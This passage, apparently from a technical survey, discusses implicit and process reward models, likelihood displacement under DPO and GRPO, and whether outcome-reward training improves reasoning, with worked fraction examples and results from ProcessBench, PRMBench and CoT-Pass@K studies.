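Preparing Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as preparing the implicit reward model with the pass-or-fail loss. Training the implicit reward model on Math-Shepherd's step labels as well did not improve it, though those labels are noisy.

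The plain log-probabilities in the second row came from the reference model itself and did surprisingly well. The DPO version also lost little or no accuracy when the reference model was left out of the scoring. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model, which had already gone through preference training, gives good steps a high probability. Dividing by that probability would then remove useful information along with the effects of length and wording.

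### Why the step scores can fail

Choosing the best complete solution is a weak test of step scores. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores could locate errors and found that they often could not. They attribute this to training, which constrains only the chain's total reward, while users rely on the scores of individual steps. Here are two invented ways to divide chain C's implicit reward of +1.0 among its steps.

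| Step of chain C | Division 1 | Running total | Division 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/32 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4/16 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 2/8 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/5 (the slip) | −0.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Division 1 scores the mistaken step as a mistake, while division 2 scores it as the best step in the chain. Both have the same total reward, so a loss that depends only on the total cannot favour either one. The model may then divide the reward according to formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers.

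There are also two rules for converting these numbers into a score for each step. The *prefix rule*, from the earlier method, applies the logistic function to the running total. The *single-step rule* applies it to the step's own score. Under division 1, the prefix rule gives the slip 0.73, because the good steps before it raise the running total, while the single-step rule gives it 0.31.

Gao and colleagues compared the rules on ProcessBench, which measures how well a score locates errors in written solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the earlier method with a pass-or-fail loss had an average F1 of 23.8 out of 100 under the prefix rule and 25.4 under the single-step rule, so changing the rule fixed little of the problem.

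Their remedy is to train the score at every token. For each partial chain they compute the average log-ratio so far,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

and minimize the average over all positions of $-\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)$ if the chain reaches the right answer, or $-\log\sigma(-\bar v_t-m)$ if it does not. The margin $m$, set to 5, pushes the two groups further apart. The score thus learns to predict whether a partial chain will succeed. That is close to the potential that Bachmann and colleagues measured, but here each partial chain comes with only one observed outcome.

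These training labels are crude because the part of a chain that ends in an error still counts as successful if the model later recovers, and a sound beginning counts as a failure if the model later makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues accept this noise to get a training signal at every token, and the new scores located errors better in all four models they tried. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench under the single-step rule.

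| Starting model | Earlier method, pass-or-fail loss | Earlier method, DPO loss | Training at every token | Explicit reward model (Q-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |

The improvement over the pass-or-fail version was 13.7 points for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest. Larger models may divide the reward sensibly without being trained to, but one model with 8 billion parameters is not enough to establish that.

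Best-of-N accuracy changed much less, rising from 25.1% to 28.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and only from 46.7% to 46.8% for Qwen3-8B. This fits the diagnosis, since selection depends on how well the score ranks whole chains, which the earlier training already addressed. However, the solutions for best-of-N selection also came from the same model as the training data and had the same format, with tags for each kind of step. ProcessBench solutions lack these tags, so some of the earlier method's failures there may come from the unfamiliar format. That would also fit the evidence that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens.

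The mismatch between training and use cannot be the whole explanation either. The new method trains an average over the partial chain, which is closer to the prefix rule, but its F1 was higher under the single-step rule (39.1 versus 32.1). The new method also differs from the earlier one in its margin and length correction. Removing the margin lowered F1 only to 37.0, so the margin accounts for little of the gain. Gao and colleagues do not report a test without the length correction.

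The scores are much less informative at the level of single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut off chains for MATH500 problems at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens at each, and had the model finish the chain. Across 2,500 such branches, the change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the chain succeeded. The size of the accumulated score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, although most of the comparisons behind that figure were probably between branches from different questions. A low correlation was to be expected, because one token seldom decides the outcome of a long chain and a single continuation is a noisy measure of the token's effect.

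## What post-training does to the likelihood of correct chains

Training on correct and incorrect chains can make a particular correct chain less likely even while the model's accuracy improves. Accuracy is the combined probability of all chains that end in the right answer, so one of them can lose probability while others gain more.

### Ranking accuracy after preference training

An early test of the assumption used general preference data, such as pairs of chat responses, rather than reasoning chains. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred output the higher likelihood. It was below 60% for most of the preference-tuned models they tested, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO. On one data set, AlpacaFarm, four of these models ranked 40% to 42%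 of pairs correctly by total log-likelihood and 53% or 54% by mean log-likelihood. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their totals, so length explains part of the shortfall, but even ranking by the mean is barely better than chance.

A low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a failure of training, because the training objective also keeps the model close to the reference model. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefers output $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$. Chen and colleagues show that a model that perfectly optimizes the objective satisfies

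$$\frac{\pi^*(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^{-}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's is $e^{-10}$ (about 1 in 22,000) under the reference model, and 90% of raters favor the preferred output, so the odds are 9 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the ratio by $9^{10}$, and the preferred output becomes about 160,000 times as likely as the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the ratio only by 9, so the preferred output is still about 2,400 times less likely, even after perfect training. The preferred output becomes the more likely one only if $\beta$ is below about 0.22.

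This limit explains little of the low accuracy in real models. On AlpacaFarm, the formula gives the four models median ideal accuracies of 93% to 99% by total log-likelihood. The limit disappears if the preference is unanimous, as when an answer checker always prefers the right answer. The ideal ratio is then infinite, and a perfectly trained model would rank every pair correctly.

Real training stops long before that point. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked incorrectly by the time it started to overfit. They prove that a pair is in the right order only once its DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the rejected output's lead in log-likelihood under the reference model. For chains D and A in the running example, $c$ is 4.5, so with $\beta=1$ the loss would have to fall to 0.011,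 but it had only reached 0.04.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. Early in DPO training, it rose with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's outputs to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Correct chains that become less likely under DPO

The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-likelihood of the preferred output rises relative to that of the rejected one. If the log-likelihood of a correct chain falls by 2 and that of an incorrect chain falls by 8, the loss improves as much as if the correct chain had risen by 6 and the incorrect chain had not changed.

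In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and paired solutions that had right answers with ones that had wrong answers. During ordinary DPO training on these pairs, the correct chains became less likely. The drop was larger if the model had first been trained to imitate those chains. When the researchers added a loss term that rewards the mean log-likelihood of the correct chain, the correct chains became more likely during training.

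| Training | Likelihood of correct chains | Likelihood of incorrect chains | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.6% |
| Imitation of correct chains | Rises | Rises | 65.2% |
| DPO | Falls | Falls further | 61.8% |
| DPO with likelihood term | Rises | Falls | 73.1% |

Only the last method changed both likelihoods in the expected directions, and it gave the highest accuracy. Ordinary DPO made the sampled correct chains less likely but still improved accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy can therefore improve while the likelihood of correct chains falls, although preventing the fall helped considerably in this comparison.

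Once a preferred response starts losing probability, it tends to keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data continued to do so in each of the next three passes. With a modified loss function that holds a preferred response closer to the reference model as its probability falls, only 4.21% did.

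### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO works with chains that the model has just sampled and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards, so it might seem to avoid this problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that it doesn't. They use the name *lazy likelihood displacement* for cases in which a correct chain $y^{+}$ gains little or no likelihood from training:

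$$\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y^{+}\mid x)<\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y^{+}\mid x)+\epsilon.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small and nonnegative, so the definition covers correct chains that become less likely or slightly more likely.

Post-training can make a correct chain less likely when it shares text with incorrect chains. Suppose a group of four chains for simplifying 16/64 has two right and two wrong answers, so their advantages are +1 and −1. One correct chain divides by 16 in one step, while the other three chains start with the same halvings and differ only in the last step. The shared halvings are valid, but they receive +1 from the correct chain and −1 from each incorrect chain, for a net of −1. The correct chain that uses them can then become less likely, unless its last step gains enough to compensate.

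Making the halving approach rarer could improve accuracy, because in this group halving led to the right answer in one chain out of three, while dividing by 16 succeeded the only time the model tried it.

Chains can also interfere with each other when their content is similar but their tokens differ. Deng and colleagues prove that penalizing a token in an incorrect chain does more harm to the likelihood of correct chains when the model's internal representations and prediction errors at that token resemble those along the correct chains. In one example, an incorrect chain counting the odd primes below 30 lists them correctly but loses 29 when it combines two lists, and answers 8 instead of 9. Penalizing words from its valid steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", did the most harm.

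The researchers sampled eight chains per question and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect chains. For each question, they restarted from the original model, made a single GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct chains. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, this average fell on a substantial share of AIME questions. For two Qwen models, it barely changed on many MATH questions. Ignoring the incorrect chains in the update usually led to much larger gains, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also reports, but on some questions the gains were smaller.

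Ignoring incorrect chains during training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only for the tokens in incorrect chains that most harm correct ones. In the single-update test, this increased the likelihood gain of correct chains for every question. It also raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

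The evidence that post-training improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it raises likelihood. The largest improvement in average accuracy, from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, comes almost entirely from the AMC competition problems, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores change in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the set has 40 problems and that the model solved only five more after post-training. Average accuracy on the other four benchmarks barely changed.

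### Falling likelihood and collapse in search agents

Likelihood displacement can be much more severe when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that learned to answer questions with a search engine. In one training run, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the updates became extremely large, and training collapsed. In single-update tests around steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely on more than half of the mixed questions.

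By step 140 of training, about 60% of responses with wrong answers started with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalized that query along with the later mistake. The retrieved text is also unlike the model's own writing, so the model assigns a lower probability to what it writes next. Incorrect responses with a low probability have a stronger effect on the update, which further lowers the likelihood of correct responses.

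The remedy is a penalty that applies only when an action in a response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. It stabilized training and improved average performance over plain GRPO by 45.2% for the smaller model and 37.1% for the larger one. Plain GRPO tends to collapse in this setting, so these gains would probably be smaller against a stable baseline. But preventing the decline in likelihood also prevented the collapse, which is fairly good evidence that the decline contributed to it.

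### A theorem about sound reasoning

Correct chains could still gain on average, even if some of them lose. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem of this kind for GRPO with a reward that depends only on the answer. Let $p$ be the share of sampled chains with sound reasoning, $a$ the chance that such a chain reaches the right answer, and $b$ the chance that a chain with flawed reasoning does. The model's accuracy is $\mu=pa+(1-p)b$. In a large group, the average advantages are

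$$\text{sound: }\ \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}},\qquad \text{flawed: }\ \frac{-p\,(a-b)}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer ($a>b$), the first average is positive and the second is negative.

Suppose 30% of the chains are sound, and 90% of the sound chains and 20% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. Accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. The average advantage is +1.00 for sound chains and −0.43 for flawed ones. But flawed chains with right answers make up 14% of all chains, and so 34% of the rewarded ones. Each of these gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound chain with the right answer. The average for flawed chains is negative only because 80% of them reach a wrong answer and get −0.83.

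The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training improves the reasoning behind right answers. If training multiplies the probability of every chain with a right answer by the same factor relative to chains with wrong answers, as the ideal solution for a pass-or-fail reward does, then the share of right-answer chains with correct reasoning stays the same.

| Relative weight of right-answer chains | Accuracy | Sound share of all chains | Sound share of right-answer chains | Chance that a flawed chain is right |
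|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 (before training) | 41% | 30% | 66% | 20% |
| × 10 | 87% | 58% | 66% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 66% | 66% | 100% |

Sound chains become more than twice as common, as the theorem predicts, but only because wrong answers disappear. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 34%. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall during training, but here it rises because the remaining flawed chains are those that happen to reach the right answer.

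The theorem alone does not imply that right answers will increasingly come from sound reasoning. If they do, the most plausible cause is transfer between questions. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number works for every fraction, while cancelling matching digits rarely works, so training on many fractions reinforces the valid method more often.

### Where the assumptions can fail

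The theorem assumes that, for each question, sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones ($a>b$), which doesn't always hold. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but always gives the right answer, 1/4. If 70% of chains do this and the other 30% use a valid method that is right 90% of the time, the average advantage is −0.41 for the sound chains and +0.18 for the flawed ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning in such cases and suggest that human feedback or examples from another source may be needed.

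The proof also assumes a large group. In a group of 16 chains for a hard question, the only right answer might be a lucky guess. That chain would get an advantage of +3.87, while any sound chain that reached a wrong answer through a late slip would get −0.26. These errors average out over many groups if $a>b$, but training on a rare right answer can still reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

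The last step of the proof is that sound reasoning becomes more likely because its average advantage is positive. This would follow if training could adjust the probability of each chain separately. In a real network, changing one chain's probability also changes others, and the experiments on likelihood displacement show that a chain with a positive advantage can become less likely.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models with RLVR on puzzle tasks. It measured whether cutting the reasoning short changes the model's answer, and whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning. Training did not generally improve either measure, and the second got worse on 17 tasks. The models could solve many of the tasks without any written reasoning, so their accuracy could rise without much change in what they wrote. This agrees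 with the earlier warning that reinforcement learning can make steps more coherent without making the derivation valid.

### CoT-Pass@K and its judge

The theorem also bears on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. The usual evidence is *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ chains reaches the right answer. A model trained with RLVR does better than its base model with one attempt, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when both get hundreds of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites this as further evidence that training adds no new solutions.

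Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K counts lucky guesses. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, requires at least one chain with both a right answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought".) If $G$ sampled chains include $D$ that meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Replacing $D$ with the number of right answers gives ordinary Pass@K. For the running example with $K=2$, Pass@2 is 0.83, the same as perfect choice would reach. CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50, because A is the only chain with both a right answer and valid steps.

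Checking so many chains by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the judge. It examined each chain several times, and they reported results for three rules, which accept a chain if any, a majority, or all of the verdicts approve it. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for all values of $K$ up to 1,024, even though the base model caught up on Pass@K. The difference was small on MATH-500, where the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement over the base model on Minerva, which, unlike the training data, has many physics problems and free-form answers.

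They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right-answer chains that the judge approved. This share rose from the first steps, which is more than the theorem guarantees, but it rose slowly. After 180 steps, accuracy was close to 100% on most of the easier training questions, but the judge still rejected a substantial share of the chains behind those answers.

### Tests of the judge

These results depend on how well the judge recognizes flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this with 720 correct solutions from two recent Qwen models. They made four altered copies of each solution and gave all the versions to three judges, including the original judge. The table shows how many the judges accepted by majority vote.

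| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One intermediate number changed | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 87% | about 92% | about 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

All three judges accepted solutions with a wrong intermediate number about as often as unchanged ones. The first three rows matter most because CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only on chains with correct answers, and the verdicts hardly differ in those rows.

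The test may be somewhat harsh on the judges, because changing one number doesn't always invalidate a derivation and a reader might reasonably treat it as a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the changed number. Their other results show that judges do respond to some differences among natural chains. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of right-answer chains from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% from newer models. It may have detected real flaws in the older models' reasoning or reacted to terse or unfamiliar writing.

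For newer models, CoT-Pass@K adds little to Pass@K. With 64 chains per question, the two differed by an average of 19.7 percentage points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. Newer models often produce dozens of chains per question that reach the right answer, and the judge has to approve only one of them.

### The effect of the prompt

The comparison between a base model and its trained version also depends on the prompt. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH for 100 steps with a prompt that suppresses its usual long reasoning. They tested the model before and after training, both with that prompt and with one that allows long reasoning. The table gives Pass@K on 250 difficult MATH problems and results on 50 especially hard ones, which the model had failed in its first 64 attempts with long reasoning suppressed. Another model judged the reasoning.

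| Model and prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Hard problems, Pass@192 | Hard problems, CoT-Pass@192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, long reasoning suppressed | 25.8% | 89.6% | 48% | 16% |
| After training, long reasoning suppressed | 62.9% | 92.8% | 64% | 52% |
| Before training, long reasoning allowed | 61.4% | 92.8% | 60% | 50% |
| After training, long reasoning allowed | 68.6% | 93.2% | 66% | 60% |

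With long reasoning suppressed, training raised CoT-Pass@192 on the hard problems by 36 points, similar to the pattern Wen and colleagues reported. But changing the prompt without training raised it by 34 points. When the model could reason at length both before and after training, training improved Pass@1 by 7.2 points, while Pass@256 barely changed. The remaining 10-point difference in CoT-Pass@192 has an interval from 0 to 20, so a real increase is possible.

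Lin and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly released a way of reasoning that the model already had. This explanation fits this small model well, but it is based on one training run. It is less certain to apply to Qwen2.5-32B, which has no separate reasoning mode that a prompt can switch on.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

A broader comparison comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which covers 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had gone through reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward, starting from a model that already wrote long reasoning. Yang divides the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

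- *Finishing* is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once the model finishes.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems where the reverse happened.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing added only 0.2 points. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

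Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang therefore examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more sampling or a closer reading, only five of them (3.5%) remained in that category.

Yang also looked for steps that made the difference between a right chain from the trained model and a wrong one from its starting model. On problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, all 26 such steps appeared in the starting model's other chains. Its successful chains would be expected to contain them, but its wrong chains did too. For 17 of the 26 steps, the wrong chains did not carry the step through.

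Other studies found larger increases in the number of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 33 problems (11%) after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed on one that it had solved before. Its success rate with eight attempts after training was 88.2%, higher than its 85.7% with 256 attempts before training.

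*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used artificial problems of controlled difficulty. On the hardest ones, the pretrained model had practically no success in 1,024 attempts, while the post-trained model solved them reliably within 16. These problems require shortcuts, and some shortcuts could be invalid steps that a reward based only on the final answer would not penalize, so the study also checked the reasoning.

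*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent's best result in two attempts after training exceeded its best in 16 before training, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, because a solution with a 2% chance on each attempt would be absent from all 16 about 72% of the time. No number of failures can prove that a solution has zero probability, but 1,024 failures on a problem would put its probability below about 0.3%.

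The disagreement may come partly from the starting models. Those in Yang's study had already learned to reason from stronger models or through extensive post-training, so reinforcement learning may have had little to add. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with chess puzzles that the difficulty of the problems also matters. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally with GRPO. Because a chess position has few legal moves, they could compute how the probability of each one changed.

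On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. A move with a 4% probability has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the model may already have produced such moves occasionally before training. On these harder puzzles, training also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three, even though the reward never favoured a wrong final move. This helps explain why Pass@1 improved in these experiments while Pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models.

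## Reward models trained to score reasoning

Reward models are trained on labelled reasoning chains to tell good ones from bad, whereas likelihood is a by-product of training a model to write text. Reward models have become fairly good at finding errors in written mathematics, but they do much worse in science and logic. They are also less useful for choosing among a strong model's answers than their benchmark scores suggest.

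### Training on answers and training on steps

An outcome reward model learns from complete chains with answer labels. Let $r$ be its score, which a logistic function keeps between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r).$$

With cross-entropy, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The pairwise loss described earlier depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question. Because cross-entropy depends on the value of each score, a score of 0.9 should mean the same chance of being right on every question.

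A process reward model applies this loss to each of the $T$ steps. It reads the question and the first $t$ steps, gives step $t$ a score $r_t$, and compares the score with the step's label $y_t$:

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big].$$

The last of chain C's four halvings is wrong, so its steps are labeled 1, 1, 1 and 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give an average loss of 0.11. If the model also scores the wrong step 0.9, the loss rises to 0.65, nearly all of it from that step. An outcome reward model is trained only on the fact that chain C ends in a wrong answer.

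The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes two common variations. The first uses the squared error $(r_t-y_t)^2$ instead when the labels are fractions. The second is a *generative* process reward model, which writes an analysis of the step before judging it and scores the step by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar score, the probability of a special token that means "no error".

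*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on a label for each step with reward models trained on one label per solution, using the same solutions for both. A large process reward model supplied both kinds of label. Training on step labels gave better reward models at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking final answers, which accepts right answers reached by flawed reasoning.

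### Where step labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a data set from the same project. Annotators marked steps of mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels a little over 75% of the time, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

*Monte Carlo estimation* labels reasoning steps by sampling instead of using annotators. Software cuts a reasoning chain off after a step, has a language model finish it several times and checks the final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight completions per step for solutions to about 500,000 problems. Their *hard label* is 1 if any of the eight reaches the correct answer, and their *soft label* is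 the share that do.

The soft label estimates what Bachmann and colleagues call the potential of a partial chain. It reflects how useful a step is, not whether it is valid, so the cancelled sixes in chain B would get a label near 1. Zhang and colleagues reduced such errors by keeping only the solutions for which sampling and a language-model judge located the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, but a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the full data with the judge's labels.

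Each step in a planning puzzle can be labeled exactly. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps from some 15,000 puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving parcels, and had a planning program grade each one. An impossible move gets 0, a move into a dead end 0.25, one that requires backtracking 0.5, a detour 0.75 and an optimal move 1. These labels avoid annotator error, but they mix validity with usefulness, since a legal move can get anything from 0.25 to 1.

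*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without step labels or known answers. For each possible location of the first error, the method inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect step, then adds up the log-probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to these signs. If the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after each good halving in chain C and a minus sign 0.7 after the slip, an error at the fourth step scores 0.9³ × 0.7 = 0.51 before taking logs, while no error scores 0.9³ × 0.3 = 0.22. The method scores many chains in one prompt, so that earlier chains serve as examples for later ones, and trains the reward model to predict the locations with the highest joint score. It needs a correction because the joint score can be misleadingly high when the error is placed at the same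 point in every chain.

### Combining step scores into a chain score

Choosing among chains requires reducing each chain's step scores to one number. The usual rules take the last step's score, the lowest score or the product of all the scores. The table uses invented scores and adds a variant of chain C whose only error is at the second step.

| Chain | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
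| A (valid) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B (cancels the sixes) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C (slips at the last halving) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Variant of C (slips at the second halving) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

All three rules give chain C a low score because its mistake is in the last step. The last-step rule fails on the variant if the reward model judges each step separately. The rule works better if each score reflects the whole chain so far, because an early mistake then lowers every later score.

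If each score is the probability that a step is sound given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the chain contains no error. However, the product penalizes long chains. Twenty steps with a score of 0.95 have a product of 0.36, while a three-step chain with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45, despite its doubtful last step. The minimum score ranks the twenty-step chain higher (0.95 against 0.5), but it also tends to fall as chains get longer if the scores are noisy.

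Gadetsky and colleagues found that choosing answers by the last step's score worked slightly better than using the product of the step scores. The choice of rule may matter less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues found that many existing process reward models often give their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. In those chains, the minimum score mostly reflects how the model rates the answer. Monte Carlo labels contribute to this, because there is nothing left to generate after the last step, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right.

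### ProcessBench and the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of step scores. It has 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A reward model or judge has to identify the first step that contains an error, or indicate that there is none. The test ignores steps after the first error because their correctness is ambiguous. For example, if a solution wrongly finds *x* = 2 and then correctly doubles it to 4, reasonable people can disagree about whether the doubling is an error.

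A reward model's scores need a threshold for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. The benchmark then computes two accuracies, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on error-free ones, and reports their harmonic mean as the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so accuracies of 60% and 90% give an F1 of 72%, slightly below their ordinary average of 75%. The gap is much larger when one accuracy is very low. A model that never reports an error is right about every error-free solution, but its F1 is 0 because it misses every error.

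Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. Up to five experts labelled each one, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The remaining solutions are therefore easier to judge than a typical sample.

The labels also show that some chains with right answers contain a flawed step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These rates are probably too high for newer models, because the chains came from 2024 models and missing justifications were counted as errors. But they show how misleading answer labels can be on hard problems. If 51.8% of the chains labelled correct are flawed and score like chains with wrong answers, then by the earlier formula for label errors, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.64.

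### PRMBench and constructed errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built PRMBench by asking GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Its 6,216 cases cover nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular reasoning, confident false statements, and theorems that do not apply to the problem. One category has no errors and tests whether a reward model accepts different valid solutions to the same problem. The score combines an F1 for sound steps with an F1 for flawed ones. Human volunteers scored 83.8.

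Researchers who construct errors can control how many there are of each kind and so find specific weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, for example, scored 73.9 on the four categories about false or inconsistent statements but only 50.4 on redundant steps. The lower score does not necessarily show a fault, because a redundant step can be valid, and a reward model trained to judge correctness should accept it.

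The mix of errors does not match what models produce naturally, because eight of the nine categories have about 750 cases each, regardless of how common that kind of error is. A rewritten step may also differ in style from the text around it, or the next step may continue as if the error had not occurred, and a reward model could learn to use such clues. Song and colleagues had volunteers check a tenth of the cases, and the volunteers judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. ProcessBench avoids these problems by using errors that models actually made, but it does not label the kind of error.

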